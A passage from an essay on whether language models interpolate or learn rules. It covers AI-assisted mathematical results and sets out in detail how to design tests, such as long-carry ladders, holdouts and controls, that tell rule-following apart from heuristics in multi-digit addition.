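Dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, but *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) credits some of the solutions to people working with heavy AI assistance. Those solutions are less useful for judging whether language models interpolate, because it is hard to tell which ideas came from the model. The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and announced on 20 November. Its formal version runs to 17 million lines of Lean (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

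### What is left of the sceptical view

The view that models recombine known methods fits many of these results well. The unit distance counterexample applied tools from one field to a problem in another. OpenAI's October release also included a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing region. Leech and colleagues report that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for studying primes, but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

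In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative, but also mentioned the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they reuse again and again. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. Sauer's and Aaronson's descriptions are compatible, since a new idea in mathematics is often a known method used in an unexpected place.

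The recombination view is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how large a "known method" is. If single steps of logic count, every proof recombines known methods, including every human one. The unit distance result has already refuted the view if only whole published arguments count. Hu and colleagues' unit rules raised the same difficulty. A defensible version between these extremes is that models apply published techniques of moderate size in new settings. It is unclear whether they also invent techniques that don't closely resemble earlier ones.

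Even if that version is right, it doesn't distinguish models from most mathematicians, and it sets no obvious limit on what models can achieve. No person knows the techniques of every field, so many useful combinations of them have probably gone untried.

Marcus's concern about reliability also still stands, because an existence proof needs only one success and doesn't show how often a model succeeds. OpenAI's model failed to solve more than nine in ten of the problems it attempted, and by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the model's proofs and repaired fourteen. Mathematicians can tolerate this record because they can check a proof before relying on it, but most questions people ask language models come with no such check.

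## How should a test be built to tell the two apart?

A good test concentrates on inputs where an interpolator, a set of heuristics and a rule would give different answers. A random sample may contain no such inputs. The tester also has to recognise failures unrelated to rules, such as a correct answer followed by a stray digit.

### What a random test leaves open

Suppose a model adds 10,000 random pairs of whole numbers below 10^10 without a mistake. If it errs on a fraction ε of all such pairs, its chance of doing this was (1 − ε)^10,000. That chance drops below 5 per cent once ε exceeds about 3/10,000, so the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than that. But there are 10^20 pairs, so this bound still allows about 3 × 10^16 wrong answers. Even a billion trials without a mistake would allow about 3 × 10^11.

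The bound also applies only to sums drawn the same way, and just one random pair in 10^10 consists of two numbers with five digits or fewer.

### The long carry

In column addition, a carry passes through a column only if its two digits add up to nine. If the sum is smaller, the carry stops, and if it is larger, the column produces a carry of its own. For a carry to start in the last column and run through all ten, the two digits in the last column must add up to at least ten, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do. In each of the other nine columns, the digits must add up to nine, as 10 of the 100 pairs do. The probability is therefore 0.45 × 0.1^9, or 4.5 × 10^-10.

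Of the 10^20 possible sums, 45 billion have such a carry, but a test of 10,000 random sums has only about one chance in 220,000 of including one. Somewhat shorter carries are also rare.

| Columns adding up to nine that the carry passes through | Expected number in 10,000 random sums |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4,050 |
| 2 or more | 360 |
| 3 or more | 32 |
| 4 or more | 2.7 |
| 5 or more | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.0000045 |

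A network that failed on every carry through three or more such columns would still score 99.7 per cent. It would pass AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers. The organiser, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, tests entries on 10,000 random pairs and ten edge cases, including the longest carries, but an entry needs only 99 per cent to pass.

The one-layer network in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) failed in this way. It reached 99 per cent accuracy but couldn't pass a carry along a series of columns. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, give the example of 555 + 446, which such a network answers with 901 instead of 1001. Adding a second layer fixed the problem, whereas adding more long carries to the training data only made the one-layer network learn faster. Quirke and colleagues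 trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or more layers and with additional long carries in the data, and 29 of the 46 made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

*Learning to Execute* (2014) pointed out that imperfect accuracy on addition could come from many shortcuts, such as ignoring carries or memorising all two-digit sums and adding longer numbers in two-digit blocks. A shortcut's accuracy depends on the length of the numbers. Ignoring carries gives the right answer for 30 per cent of random two-digit sums, but only 0.25 per cent of ten-digit ones.

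### Nine checks

The table lists the main alternatives to a random test. A "pass" means the result one would expect of a rule.

| Check | Procedure | A pass rules out | A failure rules out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity baseline | Give nearest neighbour and kernel methods the same training and test data | These baselines as an explanation of the score | The claim that this test requires a rule | A baseline with a poor measure of similarity is easy to beat |
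| Structured holdout | Retrain without a region or combination, then test on it | Dependence on close cases from that region | A learned rule that covers the region | The data may leave the answers open, or interpolation may fill the gap |
| Growing size | Test longer and longer problems | Methods that work only at the training lengths | Reliable use of one procedure at every length | Untrained positions, output limits and accumulated slips also lower the score |
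| Altered versions | Rename symbols, reorder the numbers or reword the question | Dependence on the familiar form | A method that works in any form | The new form may be harder to read |
| Search for worst cases | Have a program look for inputs that the model gets wrong | Only errors that this search could find | Correct answers on every input | The errors found may be extremely rare |
| Repeated trials | Ask the same question many times | A lucky guess | Flawless execution | A wrong rule also gives consistent answers |
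| Shifted quantity | Change something the rule ignores, such as the problem's position in a text | Dependence on that quantity | A method that ignores it | Added text may distract the model |
| Influential training data | Estimate which training examples shaped an answer | Simple copying of a stored answer | Independence from stored answers | A rule and a blend of worked examples can depend on the same documents |
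| Inspection | Locate the parts that do each step, change them and predict the effect | Mechanisms that predict a different effect | The proposed mechanism, but not every rule | Backup parts can hide the role of the ones removed |

A holdout score is hard to interpret unless the tester reports how far the holdout lies from the training data. Camposampiero and colleagues point out that some earlier image tests let a test image share only one attribute with its closest training image, while others let it share all but one, so scores from these tests aren't comparable. Their own method sets the number of shared attributes in advance and needs only one training run per network, whereas testing each group of attributes separately requires many runs.

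A test can also retrain the model with added data that wouldn't affect a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a recurrent network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, at first using only reviews without the word "film". It correctly classified 84 per cent of a withheld group of reviews that contained the word. When they added training reviews that contained the word but had the opposite sentiment to the withheld group, accuracy on that group fell to 30 per cent. The correlation between word and sentiment doesn't explain the drop by itself, although a learner might reasonably treat the word as a clue. In their experiments with points and photographs, other training sets with an equally strong correlation did much less harm.

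They also tried their measure on learners whose methods they already knew, and it gave the expected results. Every test of this kind should have such controls. Without them, a tester can't know whether the test would detect an interpolator.

Changing a quantity that should not affect the answer can expose a problem without any long inputs. He and Wu tested machines that received the number of the current step by raising that number by up to 460 on inputs of 31 to 40 symbols. This changed at most 0.05 per cent of the answers from the string-reversing machines, which had generalised to long inputs, but 33 to 55 per cent from the machines doing arithmetic modulo 5, which had not. One could test a language model in a similar way by putting the same sum after different amounts of irrelevant text.

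Inspection needs controls too. Quirke and colleagues found 48 parts, out of 152, that seemed to matter in a five-digit adder, and replaced the output of all the others with averages. The network kept 94 per cent of its accuracy, but lost all of it when they spared 48 random parts instead. In a network that also subtracted, sparing only the parts on a similar map preserved about half the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The map had missed about ten attention heads, the units that move information between positions, because several heads did the same job and removing any one of them made little difference.

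### Failures that don't show a missing rule

A holdout fairly tests whether a model has learned a rule only if the remaining data contain everything needed to learn it. For addition, the tester can list the 200 facts of the school method (100 pairs of digits, with and without an incoming carry) and check that the remaining data include each fact in every column where it can occur. Even then, a function like Kripke's "quus", which matches addition on the training examples but differs elsewhere, may fit the data equally well.

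Splitting numbers into tokens causes a subtler problem. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 receives digits in groups of three from the left, with any remainder in a shorter group. It would receive 5555555555 as 555, 555, 555 and 5, but would have to write 10000000000 as 100, 000, 000 and 00, so the groups in the question and the answer would not line up by place value. Withholding every number that contains the group 617 would also remove that token from the training numbers, and a network can't be expected to use a token it never trained on.

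A model can calculate the right answer and still output a wrong one. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes an exact arithmetic circuit built into the weights of existing language models. In all seven of the Qwen 3.5 model's failures that the paper analysed, the circuit produced every digit of the exact answer, and then the rest of the model added another digit. A limit on output length can also cut off a correct answer. Testers should therefore save the full output as well as the score.

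Tools can hide the fact that a model hasn't learned a rule. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers much better when it could run code, because it usually used a short program to do the sum. Such a test mostly measures whether the model calls the program and copies its answer correctly.

Contamination, where test questions also appear in the training data, is easy to avoid in addition. Even if a model had trained on a trillion different ten-digit sums, a new random one would have about a one in a hundred million chance of being among them. Famous edge cases such as 9999999999 + 1 are riskier because they may well appear in ordinary text. Randomly generating sums with long carries from the 45 billion available is safer.

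### Slips and missing rules

A model that has learned the rule but sometimes misapplies it should make errors that look random, whereas a model that hasn't learned the rule should fail on the same kinds of problem every time. If each of n steps fails independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability (1 − p)^n.

Bie and colleagues looked for this pattern in leading models of 2025. They asked the models to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most errors were of two kinds. The model either shifted one number sideways before adding or made what they call a close carry, carrying when a column came to 9 or failing to carry when it came to 10. These two kinds accounted for 92 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63 per cent of GPT-5's.

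They then selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many the model got right before its first error. The counts were often close to what we would expect if the slips were independent. The shifts were less random. GPT-5, whose errors were mostly shifts, did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

Independence alone doesn't show that a model uses the school method of adding by columns. Someone who uses that method and sometimes forgets a carry should forget it about as often when a column adds up to 17 as when it adds up to 10. Errors that cluster at column totals of 9 and 10 suggest that the model instead estimates the total, with random noise.

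The positions of the wrong digits can also help. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), nearly all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, with two or more in a row, and the errors were mostly in the first two digits. Random slips would be more evenly spread. A slip may also be visible when a model writes out its working. For example, a model in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) listed nine numbers correctly and then added one of them, 48, twice.

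Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that (1 − p)^n fits the decline of accuracy with length poorly. They propose that small errors in attention build up together and cause a mistake only when they cross a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, with two directions in which errors can build up, accuracy on a task of length c is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

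where r measures the noise. Suppose accuracy is 63 per cent at length 100. Independent slips would then give 80 per cent at length 50 and 40 per cent at length 200, whereas this formula gives 98 and 22 per cent. A model can therefore seem to master a task and then collapse without lacking the rule.

To separate slips from missing reasoning, Raju and Netrapalli put the procedure in the question. When models were given an explicit method for the Tower of Hanoi, their accuracy still collapsed on long lists of moves, following the predicted curve. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition did not follow the curve until the question prescribed a digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. The comparison is useful, but a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula has two adjustable numbers and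 a collection of heuristics could also produce a smooth decline.

### A complete test of ten-digit addition

Suppose a developer claims that a model can add any two whole numbers below 10^10, and that it trained on a billion random sums. The tester switches off tools, allows plenty of output, asks for only the answer and ignores commas when scoring. Before testing the model, the tester runs the same questions on three control programs:

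- The interpolator copies the answer of the nearest stored pair. With a billion stored pairs, the nearest is typically about 160,000 away, so the copied answer has roughly the right size but the wrong final digits.
- The heuristic program works out each digit from its own column and the three columns to the right, and assumes that no carry arrives from further away.
- The rule program adds by columns but makes a random slip in one column out of a thousand.

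The main questions are sums whose longest carry passes through a set number of columns that add up to nine, from 0 to 9 columns, with random digits elsewhere. Each sum with a nine-column carry is paired with one that differs in a single digit, so that the carry never starts. For example, 5555555555 + 4444444445 = 10000000000 is paired with 5555555555 + 4444444444 = 9999999999. The heuristic program gets the second sum right but answers the first with 9999990000, because it drops the carry after the fourth digit from the right.

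| Test | Interpolator | Heuristics | Rule with slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 random sums | about 0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Carries through 0 to 2 columns of nines | about 0% | 100% | 99% |
| Carries through 3 to 9 columns of nines | about 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Sums of three-digit numbers | about 0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Full-length carry and its twin | usually the same answer to both | only the twin right | both right 98% of the time |
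| Missed sums, asked again | the same error | the same error | right 99% of the time |

The random test easily detects this interpolator, but it ranks the heuristic program above the one that has the rule. Twenty sums per rung of the ladder would be enough to tell those two apart. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent on all ten rungs takes about 530 correct answers in a row on each rung, or 5,300 in total, which is about half as many questions as the random test needs.

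In practice, slips may be more common at close carries, so accuracy may decline somewhat along the ladder even if the model follows a rule. If each close carry fails 1 per cent of the time, a random ten-digit sum, which has about two, comes out right 98 per cent of the time. A sum with a full-length carry has at least nine, so it comes out right at most about 91 per cent of the time. Slips at this rate would not explain a fall to zero.

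When repeating missed questions, the tester should vary something that doesn't affect the answer, such as the wording, because a model that always picks its most probable next token will give the same answer to the same question. The tester should also try every combination of number lengths from one to ten digits. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) divided addition problems this way and found that the small model Gemma-2-2b had not learned a general method.

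A model that passes the ladder may still have learned long carries from examples, since a billion random sums contain about 270,000 in which a carry passes through four or more columns of nines. The next step is to remove these sums from the training set, check that the remaining sums still include all 200 column facts, retrain, and repeat the ladder. Success would be strong evidence that the network passes on carries by a general method. Failure would be less informative, because a rule that stops carries after three nines would also fit the reduced training set.

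An interpolator that fits a sloping plane through nearby sums would pass all of these tests. It gets every sum exactly right, so no test of its answers can distinguish it from the rule. Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, chose binary addition and multiplication because the digits change too abruptly for smooth interpolation of the raw input to work. But their results suggest that the network converts the digits into an internal value, calculates with that value, and converts the result back. Only inspecting the network's internals could show whether it does that calculation by smooth interpolation.

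A model's size can also help distinguish interpolation from rule learning. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a transformer with 57 trained weights that got all 10,010 AdderBoard questions right. At 32 bits per weight, it could store the answers to only about 50 sums, so it can't be a lookup table or a nearest-neighbour method. A small set of heuristics might still fit in the weights.

A search for worst cases is still worth the effort, because adversaries found flaws in KataGo that ordinary games had not revealed. For addition, a program could change one digit at a time and keep the changes that make the model less confident in the right answer. Certainty would require a proof. In *PolyAdd*, Drechsler argues that only formal verification can ensure that the adder circuits in computer chips are correct, and proves that for several standard designs the verification time grows only polynomially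 with the length of the numbers. A trained network lacks the regular structure that makes such efficient verification possible.

### When the training data are secret

Without the training data, outsiders can't run a similarity baseline on the examples the model was trained on, withhold a region of inputs from training, or trace influential documents. They can still vary the length and form of the questions, repeat them, shift their position, and search for worst cases. If the weights are public, they can also inspect how the model computes its answers.

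Testers can be nearly certain that a particular sum is new to the model, but they can't be as sure that it never trained on similar sums. Long carries are rare in random data, but a developer may have added millions of them. Zarechnev did this, and training became much more reliable. If a developer doesn't disclose its training data, its model could therefore pass the ladder without having generalized from short carries to long ones. Passing would still be good evidence that the model can add, because no training set could contain most of the 45 billion full-length carries.

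Some consistency checks don't need an answer key. For example, a model that has the rule should give the same answer to a + b and b + a. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models skilled at ordinary addition failed this check or did poorly with unfamiliar symbols. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) tests whether models can still add when the symbols have misleading associations. A model may fail these symbol tests because it has trouble reading the question, so the tester should first check that it can translate the symbols back into digits.

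A tester can also invent an operation, for example by filling a ten-by-ten table with random digits and asking the model to apply it to each column of two long numbers. No training set would contain that table. But the tester has to include the table in the question, so success shows only that the model can follow a new rule. To test whether the model can find a rule, the tester would instead give worked examples that together cover all 100 entries.
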